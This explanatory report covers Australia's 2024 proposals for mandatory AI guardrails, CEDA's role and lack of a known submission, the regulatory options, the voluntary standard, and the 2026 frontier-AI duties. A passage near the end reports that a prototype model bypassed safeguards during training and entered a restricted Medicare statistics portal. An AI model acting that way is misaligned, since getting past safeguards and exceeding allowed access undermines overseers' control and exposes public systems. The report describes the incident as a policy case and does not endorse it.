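# CEDA's response to Australia's 2024 proposals for mandatory AI guardrails

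## What the government proposed and who CEDA is

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten binding duties, which it called guardrails, for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) in settings where it could do serious harm. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources published them for comment in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). The government had not yet decided how to define "high-risk" AI or what kind of law should impose the guardrails. Both questions mattered to the Committee for Economic Development of Australia (CEDA), a policy think tank whose members include organisations that use AI and would have to comply.

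### CEDA and its earlier work on AI

The economist Sir Douglas Copland founded CEDA in 1960. CEDA describes itself as independent and non-partisan, and draws its members from business, government, universities and the community sector. According to CEDA's *Membership with Impact* (2025), a brochure for prospective members, state government bodies are the largest group of members, at 17 per cent, followed by education and training at 9 per cent. Members pay between $6,000 and $23,500 a year. Those on the top tier can nominate twenty people to vote at the annual general meeting, while those on the bottom tier can nominate two.

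Most of CEDA's revenue comes from memberships and events. For 2024–25, CEDA (2025) reported about 400 members, revenue of $8.6 million and a loss of $2.6 million. The top membership fee is roughly 0.25 per cent of that revenue, so no single membership is likely to buy much influence. Organisations may have more influence through supporting particular projects or taking part in governance. The board that year included people from PwC, Deloitte, KPMG and ANZ, and employees of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services sat on CEDA's state advisory councils.

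*AI Principles to Practice* (2022), CEDA's main early publication on the subject, had the backing of Google and IBM, though CEDA took responsibility for the conclusions. It grew out of workshops in late 2021 and early 2022 with CEDA members on how they were applying ethical principles for AI. Of the participants, 88 per cent expected trust and consumer confidence in AI to be a high priority for their organisation in future, but only 12 per cent said it was one already. A third thought that business leaders in their organisation misunderstood responsible AI practices. CEDA cautioned that the results were not statistically representative and that participants probably worked for the more engaged organisations, in which case other organisations would be doing worse.

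CEDA has also worked with the government on AI, so it was not simply an outside critic of the government's policy. It runs an annual AI Leadership Summit with the National AI Centre, a government body, and says their joint work led to the voluntary AI safety standard released alongside the 2024 proposals.

### The case for acting before harm occurs

The consultation ran from 5 September to 4 October 2024, and the government had published 275 submissions by 17 October, according to *Taking responsibility*, a law firm's briefing (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). The Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports in *Published responses* that it received more than 300 submissions, and warns that technical problems during the consultation might have left some missing from its site.

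Australia's general laws on privacy, consumer protection, copyright and discrimination already apply to businesses that use AI, and fields such as medical devices and financial services have their own rules. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources objected to the timing and reach of these laws. Under most of them, a regulator or court acts after someone has been harmed. The department wanted more ex ante regulation, meaning rules that require organisations to take steps to prevent harm.

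The department's reasoning starts with a person harmed by an AI system. Lawmakers wrote many existing statutes assuming that humans make the decisions, so responsibility is hard to assign when a system makes them. The person may not know that AI played a part, or may not have access to the information needed to prove it. Remedies can be indirect or missing. Many existing duties also fall on the business that uses a model, even when the fault lies in how another company trained it. For these reasons, and because one faulty system can spread quickly across an economy, the department concluded that waiting for lengthy and costly litigation to change industry practice was a poor plan.

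Some preventive rules already exist. Makers of medical devices must meet safety obligations before they sell their products, and since March 2024 an enforceable code has required search engines to take steps against AI-generated child abuse and terrorist material. The department argued that such duties are patchy and depend on the sector in which AI is used.

The department offered less Australian evidence than its argument needed. Most of the harms it described happened overseas, including an Amazon hiring program, later abandoned, that favoured men, and a faked recording of a politician just before Slovakia's election. Its evidence of gaps in Australian law came mainly from earlier submissions, and it did not follow an Australian case from the injury through to a failed remedy.

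### Which AI would count as high-risk

For systems with known or foreseeable uses, the department proposed six principles. An organisation would have to consider, as a whole, the risk of:

- (a) unjustified harm to a person's rights under Australian human rights law or Australia's international obligations. Australia has no national charter of rights, so the department tied this principle to discrimination statutes and treaties;
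- (b) harm to a person's physical or mental health or safety, as with an AI-driven oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, whom doctors then undertreated;
- (c) adverse legal effects on a person, defamation, or effects of similar weight, such as loss of access to housing or finance;
- (d) harm to groups of people, or to the collective rights of cultural groups, including First Nations people;
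- (e) harm to the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law, for instance through election disinformation;
- (f) the severity and extent of any of the harms in (a) to (e).

Almost any software could have some small effect covered by the first five principles, so separating high risk from low depends on principle (f). Under it, an organisation would consider who could be harmed, how many people, how severe and how likely the harm would be, and how well its precautions work. The department set no score or threshold, so two careful organisations could assess the same product and disagree. Because precautions count, a company that has controlled a risk well might also conclude that its system is not high-risk, and so escape the guardrail that would require it to keep the controls in place.

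The alternative was a list of high-risk uses, as in the European Union's AI Act and a bill then before Canada's parliament. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarised the foreign lists under headings such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and law enforcement, and asked whether they would suit Australia. A list lets a business look up whether its use of AI counts as high-risk. In 2022, workshop participants told CEDA that lists of high-risk and prohibited applications would be among the most helpful forms of guidance.

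The department worried that regulating a whole field, such as employment, would capture many harmless uses. The EU addresses this with exemptions, including one for systems that perform a narrow procedural task. The department also thought principles would work better for new kinds of AI. It was open to a mixed approach, and asked whether principles with worked examples would give enough certainty. It also proposed treating defence and national security separately from civilian uses, as other countries do, and asked whether Australia should ban some uses outright.

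The department proposed a separate rule for general-purpose AI (GPAI). It defined a GPAI model as one that people can use, or adapt for use, "for a variety of purposes", either directly or inside other systems. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Nobody can foresee every use of such a model, and by the time a danger becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it. The department therefore proposed to apply the guardrails to all GPAI models, regardless of how they are used.

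The definition contains no test of size or ability, so it would cover a modest model that people mostly use to draft emails as well as the most powerful models. Canada's bill was similarly broad, while the EU sets basic duties for all GPAI models and adds more for those that pose "systemic risk". The department invited views on narrower approaches, including a threshold based on computing power, a judgement by a scientific panel, or a reduced set of guardrails for some models.

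### The ten guardrails

The guardrails would bind developers, who design, build, train, adapt or combine AI models and applications, and deployers, who supply or use an AI system to provide a product or service. One organisation can be both. People who only use or encounter the product would have no new duties. The department proposed giving each duty to whoever can best control the risk.

| Guardrail | Developer | Deployer |
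|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Publishes governance policies, roles and a compliance strategy | Publishes its own, including who oversees the system in use |
| 2. Risk management | Identifies and reduces known or foreseeable risks | Manages the risks of its particular use and watches for new ones |
| 3. Data governance | Checks data quality, records its origin and stores it securely | Evaluates and protects any data it adds |
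| 4. Testing | Tests performance; GPAI developers also probe for dangerous capabilities | Monitors the system in operation |
| 5. Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand it and intervene | Trains the people who oversee it |
| 6. Informing end users | Builds in ways to label AI-generated content | Labels such content and tells people when AI decides about them or interacts with them |
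| 7. Challenge | No separate duty | Sets up a process for complaints |
| 8. Supply-chain transparency | Explains the system's capabilities, limits and risks to deployers | Reports incidents and new risks to the developer |
| 9. Records | Keeps technical documentation | Keeps records of deployment and use |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Checks compliance before deployment | May need a new assessment after retraining or major changes |

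The Department of Industry, Science and Resources had not settled two details that could change the burden considerably. It had not decided whether developers could carry out their own conformity assessments or would need an outside body or regulator to do it. It also had not decided how far a business could adapt a model it had bought before it became a developer and took on heavier duties. The department recognised that record-keeping could be a burden for small firms, and suggested that they might keep less detailed documentation.

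### Three ways to make them law

Under option 1, which relies on existing law, Parliament would pass no general AI statute. Departments would review the Acts they administer and propose amendments sector by sector, and current regulators would enforce them. Businesses already know these laws and regulators. A firm that works in a single sector would run less risk of duplicate rules, and the government could learn as it went. However, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected agencies to adopt the guardrails in different ways and at different speeds. It also expected some regulators to give AI a lower priority than other work or to lack the skills to regulate it. Firms working across several sectors would face inconsistent rules.

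The department added that option 1 could introduce pre-market duties only where existing regimes already allow them, as therapeutic goods law does. This objection depends partly on how the department defined the option. Parliament could in principle widen an Act's scope when amending it, and the department accepted that further reform might have to accompany option 1.

Option 2 is framework legislation. Parliament would pass one new Act containing the definitions, the threshold for high risk and the guardrails, but nobody could enforce these provisions until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. The existing regulator in each field would then enforce them, using that field's existing penalties. The government could maintain a single set of concepts and align it with other countries' rules. However, many agencies would have to change their laws at about the same time, which would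 cause delay. The department listed better coverage of regulatory gaps among this option's benefits and surviving gaps among its limits. Coverage would improve only if the amendments followed, and only within the scope of each existing Act, so the duties might still not apply to developers.

Option 3 is a standalone AI Act, with duties enforceable in their own right across the whole economy. An independent AI regulator, either a new body or an existing one with wider powers, would oversee it. The department said this option would provide the most consistent definitions and enforcement and would apply directly to developers. It would also let one regulator build expertise and share it with the others. The drawbacks are the risk of duplicate obligations, the difficulty of coordinating regulators, and the time and money needed to set up or choose the AI regulator. To limit duplication, a sector's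 own law could take precedence wherever it already met the Act's standard. Canada's bill, for example, excluded AI in medical devices.

The department did not state a preference, but it suggested that "good legislative design" could deal with the duplication and coordination problems of a standalone Act. It offered no comparable remedy for the gaps that framework legislation would leave.

### An illustration: a CV-screening tool

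The Department of Industry, Science and Resources gave automated CV scanning as an example of a high-risk use of AI. A retailer that receives 10,000 job applications a year, for instance, might buy a software company's tool that scores each CV and rejects the lower-scoring half before any recruiter sees them.

Principle (a) applies because the tool could discriminate by sex, race, age or disability, perhaps after learning from the company's past hiring. Health and safety, under (b), is a weaker ground, though repeated rejection may affect someone's mental health. Under (c), losing a chance of work is a significant effect on a person, and the department specifically mentioned recruitment without human intervention. Principle (d) applies if the errors fall mainly on one group. Under (e), one retailer's hiring poses little threat to the economy or society, but the same tool used by hundreds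 of employers might. Under (f), the tool automatically rejects 5,000 applications a year with no human check, and each rejection has some consequence. Taken together, these principles make the tool high-risk. The answer would be less certain if recruiters read every application and used the score only to decide which to open first. A list that named recruitment would cover both versions unless it contained an exemption.

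The software company is the developer and the retailer is the deployer. Before the sale, the developer would have to test the tool for differences between groups, document the results and complete a conformity assessment. The retailer would have to monitor the tool, tell applicants about it and give them a way to complain.

How much of this anyone could enforce depends on the option. Under option 1, Parliament might amend workplace or anti-discrimination law, and the existing regulators would enforce it against the retailer. If the chosen law covered only employers, it would not apply to the software company. Option 2 would give the retailer and its regulator a common definition of high-risk AI and a common set of guardrails, but neither would be binding until Parliament linked the workplace or discrimination statute to the framework, and the software company could still fall outside the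 law. Under a standalone AI Act, both companies would have duties from the start. The AI regulator could demand the software company's test records before any applicant had missed out on a job, and a rejected applicant could still bring a discrimination claim under existing law.

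## How CEDA would define high-risk AI and regulate it

A search found no CEDA submission on the guardrails, so CEDA's views on the definition of high-risk AI, on general-purpose AI and on the three regulatory options remain unknown. CEDA may still have submitted one, since not everyone who responded to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources agreed to publication. CEDA has written about AI elsewhere, and other organisations argued in detail about how to define high-risk AI and how to regulate it.

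### What CEDA has published on regulating AI

CEDA states its position most directly on its AI web page, where it writes that AI offers "immense opportunity and disruption" and that Australia therefore "requires a considered approach to regulation". Almost anyone in the consultation could agree with that. To show the size of the opportunity, CEDA cites an estimate by the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic research body. The commission estimates that AI could raise Australia's multifactor productivity (output from a given amount of labour and capital) by 2.3 per cent over a decade, worth $116 billion. In August 2025 the commission also urged the government to hold off on guardrails for high-risk AI, according to Michael West Media's *Clamps on AI could mire Australia in productivity mud* (2025), but CEDA's page does not include that recommendation.

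CEDA's *Impact Report 2024-2025* (2025) covers the year of the consultation. CEDA lists ten of its policy recommendations and their outcomes. The recommendations cover subjects such as skilled visas, rent assistance and aged-care wages, but none concerns AI law. CEDA also doesn't mention a guardrails submission in a separate passage on its AI work. This is weak evidence that CEDA sent nothing, because organisations use impact reports to advertise successes and the guardrails had not become law.

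CEDA's AI recommendations to the federal government's Economic Reform Roundtable in August 2025 were about how government should use AI. CEDA's *AI Leadership Summit 2025 Highlights* (2025) contains the text. CEDA wanted pilots in which public agencies use AI to make better and faster regulatory decisions, especially where barriers hold back investment in housing, energy, decarbonisation and climate adaptation. It thought risk aversion was keeping AI out of the public sector, and attributed that caution partly to robodebt, an automated scheme through which the federal government unlawfully demanded repayments from welfare recipients.

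Some of these pilots could be high-risk under the government's proposals. For example, if an agency used AI to refuse permits, the refusals could have adverse legal effects on applicants, which principle (c) covers. CEDA recommends sharing lessons across government to build confidence and expertise, but does not say which safeguards an agency would need before starting such a pilot.

In the same document, CEDA complained about the cost of differing rules in areas such as occupational licensing and environmental approvals across Australia's states and territories. All three options for the guardrails are federal, so this complaint doesn't favour any of them, including a single AI Act. CEDA also wanted more focus on "desired outcomes over prescriptive process", but it was describing a benefit it expected regulators to get from using AI, not how they should regulate it.

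CEDA's older work also doesn't establish how it would define or regulate high-risk AI. In its 2022 report, CEDA argued that organisations earn trust only if they apply ethical principles consistently in daily practice and report the results openly. Otherwise, ambitious principles could reduce trust by raising expectations that organisations fail to meet. This argument is consistent with guardrails on accountability and record-keeping, but it was about principles that organisations adopt voluntarily, and CEDA made it two years before the government proposed binding duties. The workshop participants who asked for lists of high-risk and prohibited uses were also asking for guidance, and they were not speaking for CEDA.

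*AI regulation in Australia*, the article on CEDA's website that deals most directly with the proposals, is an opinion piece giving the view of the Actuaries Institute, the professional body for actuaries. The institute argues that involving AI practitioners could be the key to effective guardrails. CEDA may yet have more to report about its own network, because in 2026 it included dedicated questions on AI adoption, regulation and strategy in a survey for the first time.

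### Principles, lists and general-purpose AI

Most critics of the department's six principles wanted to add to them rather than discard them. The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, found them too ambiguous, and its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) proposes a hybrid definition instead. Swinburne University of Technology (2024) similarly said the principles were closer to "a set of issues and potential harms" to consider. It suggested aligning them with Australia's existing AI Ethics Principles, which already identify the main areas of risk. Ai Group (2024), an employers' association, supported principles with worked examples, and the consumer group CHOICE also favoured a definition based on principles.

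The disagreement is over what legal force a list should have. Swinburne accepted an illustrative list that the government could update as new uses emerged, but thought it should neither determine what counts as high-risk nor limit where the law applies. Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), issued by a Senate committee in November, instead recommends principles supplemented by a non-exhaustive list of "explicitly defined" high-risk uses. Every listed use would be high-risk, and unlisted uses could still qualify under the principles. Science & Technology Australia's *AI Mandatory Guardrails* (2024) also supports principles plus a specific list, to provide both certainty and flexibility.

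The difference would affect the milder version of the retailer's CV-screening tool, in which recruiters read every application. If the list included recruitment, the committee's approach would cover the tool automatically. Under Swinburne's approach, the retailer would still have to weigh the possible harms and might reasonably decide that the tool was not high-risk. The committee's approach gives businesses more certainty, though they would have to interpret any exemptions Parliament added for harmless uses.

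Ai Group also objected to a binary test that classes AI as either high-risk or not. This is a problem whichever definition the government chooses. An organisation just above the threshold would have all the duties and one just below it would have none, even though their systems might be almost equally dangerous. The department's principles make this worse because they don't say where the threshold lies. Ai Group was particularly worried that small and medium-sized businesses might have to hire compliance officers or consultants with money they would otherwise spend on activities such as research and development. Misclassifying a borderline system would matter less if duties increased with the level of risk, but the government would then have to define several thresholds.

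Opinions differed more on general-purpose AI (GPAI). The Senate committee supported the department's broad approach and recommended that the list of high-risk uses explicitly include general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. AIIA opposed treating all GPAI as high-risk.

The committee's recommendation fits awkwardly with a list that is supposed to contain uses, because a large language model is a technology. Putting the model on the list would make it high-risk however a business used it. This is defensible if the main danger comes from what the model can do, since only its developer can test for that before release. It is much harder to defend for a small model with no unusual abilities. A threshold based on capability would deal with AIIA's objection and still cover the most powerful models.

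The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* makes no specific recommendations but asks for clarity on the meaning of general-purpose AI (GPAI). It quotes a passage in which the department describes GPAI models as "AI systems that could be used for a wide range of purposes". Elsewhere the department treats a model as a component that developers can build into a system. The distinction matters to a bank that builds a customer-service chatbot with a general-purpose model it has bought. The chatbot could be high-risk automatically if "GPAI" also covers systems, but if the term means only the underlying model, the chatbot might be high-risk only because of how the bank uses it.

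### Existing law, a framework or a new Act

Financial firms already work under detailed regulation, and their representatives saw little reason to add an AI statute. The Australian Financial Markets Association (AFMA) wanted the government to adjust existing frameworks wherever possible, and only for risks that firms' current practices don't manage. It rejected a broad AI Act and an "EU-style Bill". But AFMA also asked for consistent treatment across existing laws, which the department thought option 1 would struggle to deliver. Framework legislation would be more consistent, but it would be specific to AI, and AFMA saw no need for AI-specific legislation.

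The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC, 2024), which regulates much of the same industry, was less confident in existing law. It acknowledged "likely gaps and uncertainties" in how current laws prevent AI-related harm, particularly while developers are still building a system. ASIC's experience gives this view some weight, but the department had already identified these gaps, so ASIC's agreement is not fully independent evidence of them. ASIC also supported ex ante rules for high-risk settings. This doesn't mean it supported a new Act, since all three options could include such rules.

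In *Response to proposals paper on introducing mandatory guardrails for AI*, the academics Reddy, Ouyang and colleagues recommended the middle option, a framework together with amendments to existing law. Their examples of high-risk fields were law enforcement, healthcare, transport and financial services. The last three have specialist regulators that could apply shared definitions using knowledge a new AI regulator would take years to build. The approach looks weaker where the developer might fall outside the amended Acts, as with the CV-screening tool.

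That gap is a large part of the case for a standalone Act. CHOICE argued that guardrails have to apply throughout the AI supply chain, and wanted an AI Act and an AI Commissioner. ACCAN, the Australian Communications Consumer Action Network, supported a mandatory approach across the whole economy as a default baseline for government and business. This baseline would help consumers most where no sector-specific law applies. They could expect a developer to have tested its product without first working out which industry's rules covered it.

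The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—AI guardrails in high-risk settings* (2024) recommends option 3. The academy's *Submission on the Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* (2024) describes guardrails as urgent because AI development "will not pause" while governments design policy. The academy also warned against disproportionate burdens on research. Urgency may not favour a standalone Act, however, because amending a single existing law could protect people in one sector before a new AI regulator was ready. Option 3 is better if the aim is to cover the whole economy.

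Supporters of a new Act also differed on who should enforce it. Science & Technology Australia, which wanted an AI Act too, proposed an Australian AI Agency that would oversee regulation and support research, workforce development and industry engagement. Combining these jobs would concentrate scarce expertise in one place, but the agency would have to both promote the industry and police it, which could make it reluctant to act against companies it had helped. The AI Commissioner that CHOICE proposed would avoid this conflict if the commissioner's only job were to enforce the law.

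The Productivity Commission's *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) argues that regulation should enable rather than stifle AI adoption. Michael West Media reported that by August 2025 the commission was warning that "poorly designed" regulation could limit AI's benefits, and that its position was fuelling calls to use technology-specific rules only as a last resort. Under that test, the government would need to show that existing laws fail and that amending them would not be enough, which the department's mostly overseas examples did not do.

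Waiting for Australian evidence means someone has to be harmed first. Parliament might accept that risk for a faulty tool that ranks job applicants, and amend the law once it understood the problem. Waiting would be riskier for a system that could injure many people before a regulator noticed. The choice between the options therefore depends partly on how quickly Australia could detect and correct a failure, and on how much the guardrails would cost.

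## The voluntary standard and what became of the proposals

In September 2024, alongside the mandatory proposals, the government released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), which set out guardrails that organisations could adopt immediately. Thirteen months later, the government replaced the standard with shorter guidance. The ten mandatory guardrails never became law. In November 2026, the government instead announced binding duties for a much smaller group, the companies that build the most advanced AI models.

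### The voluntary guardrails

The standard was for every organisation that builds or uses AI, even for low-risk purposes. An organisation following it would appoint an overall owner for its use of AI, write an AI strategy and work out what training its staff needed. It would assess each system's risks and repeat the assessment while the system was in use. It would test each system against criteria set in advance before deploying it, and watch for changes in behaviour afterwards. It would also keep an inventory of its AI systems.

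The Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote the first version mainly for deployers. They make up most of the Australian businesses using AI, and feedback to the department suggested that they needed guidance most. The department left more complex advice for developers to a later version. In the meantime, deployers were to pass the guardrails on to their suppliers through contracts. The retailer in the CV-screening example could refuse to buy the tool unless the software company shared its test results. A large retailer might succeed, but a small shop would probably have to accept the company's usual terms. A law could bind the software company regardless of who its customers were.

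Nine of the voluntary guardrails closely matched the mandatory ones. The tenth mandatory guardrail was a conformity assessment, a check before deployment that the organisation had complied with the rules. The voluntary standard instead asked organisations to engage with the people a system affects throughout the system's life, with a focus on safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness. The department said organisations could still prepare for conformity assessments by improving their records, transparency and testing.

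Engagement also affected the rest of the voluntary list, because an organisation was supposed to start its risk assessment from the harms its stakeholders might suffer. The retailer might ask disabled jobseekers how a CV-scoring tool could disadvantage them, and then test for that. However, nobody outside the company would check whether it had asked, or what it had done with the answers. Conformity assessment has a different weakness, because a company could in principle pass one without speaking to anyone its system affects.

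### Preparation, substitute or source of confusion

The department presented the standard partly as preparation, writing that it "sets expectations for what future legislation may look like". It also gave reasons to adopt the standard even without a new law, namely that organisations were following inconsistent practices, that they were confused about what responsible use required, and that good governance could give them a competitive advantage. A disclaimer at the front said that publication did not commit the government to a particular course of action, so a company that adopted the standard only to get ahead of the law was taking a risk.

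The standard could have caused some confusion of its own. The government had published two lists of ten guardrails at the same time, one voluntary and one proposed as mandatory. Their contents were nearly the same, and the voluntary list often used the word "must" in its instructions to organisations.

CEDA claims a part in creating the standard, but a search found no statement in which it calls the standard preparation for binding rules, a substitute for them or a source of confusion. In *AI is changing the world order*, its web page on AI, CEDA describes the guidance that replaced the standard as "simplified" and "value-first". The page is promotional and doesn't assess the standard, though "simplified" might mean that CEDA found the original too complicated.

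In *Australia's AI blueprint to build trust and drive innovation* (2026), an opinion article on CEDA's website, Mahesh Krishnan of the technology company Fujitsu, a CEDA member, calls the standard's purpose "largely preparatory", meaning that it readied businesses for possible mandatory guardrails. This is Krishnan's view, not CEDA's. Krishnan wrote the article after the government had replaced the standard, so it is not good evidence of how businesses saw the standard in 2024.

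### From ten guardrails to six practices

The National AI Centre launched its Guidance for AI Adoption at CEDA's AI Leadership Summit in October 2025. The guidance reduced the ten guardrails to six practices. According to Krishnan's list, an organisation should name the people responsible for its AI, work out whom the AI could affect and prepare for that, manage the risks, tell others what they need to know, check its systems before and during use, and make sure humans can step in.

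Accountability, risk management, testing and human oversight each kept a heading. Judging by the titles, "share essential information" combines the guardrails on informing users and on transparency between companies, while "understand impacts" covers stakeholder engagement. Data governance, record-keeping and the right to challenge a decision no longer have headings of their own, so an organisation that read only the six titles could miss them.

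The guidance also contains more technical "implementation practices". Krishnan writes that these include AI management systems and accountability maps, which make an organisation's governance easier to audit. Krishnan adds that the guidance deals directly with the unpredictable behaviour of general-purpose AI, and considers it a practical middle way between the European Union's prescriptive law and the United States' market-led approach.

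But Krishnan also thinks relying on voluntary guidance is a serious problem. Australia depends on goodwill and on general laws that are often immature, and it can be hard to prove that a complex system discriminated or to decide who is liable when an autonomous one causes harm. Small firms may lack the resources to follow such sophisticated guidance. Fujitsu advises customers on adopting AI, so it has a commercial interest in companies taking governance seriously, but Krishnan's point about liability is close to the department's 2024 argument for acting before harm occurs.

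Some companies also wanted firmer rules for commercial reasons. Digital Watch's *Innovation versus risk shapes Australia's AI debate* reports that speakers, including representatives of NVIDIA and OpenAI, welcomed the direction of the new guidance but wanted more certainty so that stalled investment could proceed. A partner at the law firm Clayton Utz warned that too many rules could stifle innovation. These views are compatible, since a business can want both few rules and certainty about them.

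CEDA claims that it "directly shaped" the guidance. As support, it says that the guidance was launched at its summit and that its "convening power" put the announcement in front of influential business and policy leaders. This shows that CEDA helped publicise the guidance, but doesn't show that it influenced the content. CEDA may well have had some influence, given its joint work with the National AI Centre. Better evidence would be a draft that CEDA commented on, or an acknowledgement from the centre. The Australian Government (2026) doesn't mention CEDA in its account of the guidance, and says the centre simplified its resources in partnership with business.gov.au, the government's website for businesses.

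### The government falls back on existing law

In November 2024, a month after the consultation closed, the Senate committee on AI recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses across the whole economy, in effect option 3. Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*, the committee's chapter on the subject, includes a warning from the Law Council of Australia that AI poses both foreseeable risks and risks that may emerge only later. A law can require companies to test for foreseeable harms, but for dangers nobody has identified yet, it can do little more than require them to monitor their systems and report what goes wrong.

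Nine months later the Productivity Commission gave nearly the opposite advice, to hold off on the guardrails. Its *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), released on 5 August, was an interim report with draft recommendations. *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption* (Pollock, 2025) reported that the commission wanted an "outcomes-based approach" built on existing laws. Under such an approach, a regulator would care more about whether an employer's hiring was discriminatory than about whether the employer had kept the right documents.

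The commission expected AI to raise labour productivity by about 4.3 per cent over a decade. This estimate is a reason to take the cost of regulation seriously, but it does not show how much of the gain the guardrails would have prevented. The commission was also asked specifically for priority reforms that would enhance productivity, according to the terms of reference in its final report (Productivity Commission 2025), while the Senate committee was looking at AI's risks more broadly.

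The government published its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, eight days before the date on the commission's final report. In the plan's section on risk, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the government promised to introduce "targeted laws where needed" and keep protections proportionate.

The government was clearer in its March 2026 reply to the Senate committee. It gave a single response to seven of the committee's thirteen main recommendations, including the call for a dedicated Act. It wrote that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI's risks, and did not commit to the new Act.

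This was closest to option 1, which would have written the ten guardrails into existing laws. But the reply describes separate projects, including a legal duty on technology companies to make online services safer, restrictions on "nudify" apps, privacy reform and a review of medical device software. None of these would impose the guardrails as a set. Any harm the projects don't cover would still be left to the general laws that the department had found inadequate in 2024.

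The government also provided $29.8 million over four years for an Australian AI Safety Institute to test the most advanced models and advise ministers and regulators. The government said the institute "will not be a regulator". If it found a dangerous model, it could warn other agencies, but they would need their own powers to act.

### Binding duties for frontier companies

The government's position began to change in July 2026. In the media release *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and the ministers Tim Ayres and Andrew Charlton promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. Ministers also issued a list of safety priorities that month. The list included workplace safety, surveillance pricing and a framework for automated decisions by government, according to Henry Fraser (2026), writing for the research centre ADM+S. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new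 course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) reports that a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would coordinate the design of the standards.

A consultation paper followed in September. According to *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026), the first proposals covered data centres of 30 megawatts or more and set safety conditions, including incident reporting, for training the most advanced ("frontier") AI models.

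The same month, the government learned of such an incident. In June, a prototype OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and entered a restricted part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not alert the government until September, when it emailed a generic inbox that staff check once a day. The government commissioned a rapid review.

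On 10 November Albanese announced binding safety and security duties for frontier AI companies and a new regulator that could impose significant penalties. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly notify the government of incidents. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of each company's safety and security framework.

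The Medicare incident only partly explains the measures, which White describes as the government's response to it. The government had promised the standards in July, before it knew about the incident. More plausibly, the incident made the safety duties more urgent and gave the government an Australian example, which the department had largely lacked in 2024.

Albanese also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review. Xinhua reports that the review asked the government to consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour, meaning AI behaviour that the developer did not intend, and to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches. The government could therefore keep its promise and still decide against both measures.

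No bill for the frontier duties had appeared by late November 2026. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the government had set no date for the legislation. Two weeks later, Neely wrote that the government intended to legislate the national standards in early 2027. By then the government had released separate draft bills on privacy and on a digital duty of care. A new parliamentary committee on AI published its final report in November. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the report makes more than 40 recommendations and its subjects include a safety regulator.

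### How the new duties differ from the 2024 plan

| | 2024 proposals | November 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers | Developers of the most advanced models |
| What brings them under the rules | A high-risk use, or any general-purpose model | Being a frontier AI company that operates in Australia |
| Outside checks | Conformity assessment, possibly by the developer itself | Independent evaluation of models |
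| Incident reports | From deployer to developer | From company to government |
| Enforcement | Existing regulators or an AI regulator, depending on the option | A new AI safety regulator |

The new plan suits the Medicare incident better than the 2024 guardrails would have. OpenAI's model was still in training, so a conformity assessment before deployment might have come too late. The guardrails would have required developers of general-purpose models to test for dangerous capabilities, but did not include a general duty to report incidents to the government quickly.

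The new plan does very little about the CV-screening tool. The retailer and the software company would have no duties because neither develops frontier models. If the tool ran on a frontier model, that model's developer would have to secure the model and let outsiders evaluate it. Nothing in Xinhua's and White's accounts suggests that anyone would have to test the tool for discrimination or give rejected applicants a way to complain.

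The definition of a frontier company could also cause trouble, because it depends on how a model compares with its rivals. EconoTimes reports that the government means developers of "the most technologically advanced models". This deals with the complaint that the 2024 proposals would treat every general-purpose model as high-risk, but a model could fall behind its rivals and remain just as capable of breaking into a government website. A fixed test of a model's abilities would avoid this problem, though officials would have to decide which abilities count and how to measure them.

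Privacy law will soon give deployers one new duty. From 10 December 2026, Neely explains, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program makes, or substantially helps to make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. The privacy regulator advises that human review of the output does not remove this duty. The retailer would probably have to disclose its CV-screening tool even if recruiters made the final decisions. But this duty is much weaker than the 2024 proposal to tell people when AI makes decisions about them, because few applicants will read a privacy policy. Neely also warns that when duties arrive one at a time, each looks narrow and company boards can underestimate their total exposure.

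A brief search found no CEDA statement on the November measures or on the government's earlier decision to rely on existing law. CEDA's members include state agencies and universities, which are much more likely to use AI than to train frontier models. The 2024 guardrails could therefore have applied to many of them, but the 2026 duties probably would not. Microsoft and Amazon, whose employees have sat on CEDA's state advisory councils, both develop AI models, and whether the duties would apply to them depends on how the government defines a frontier model.
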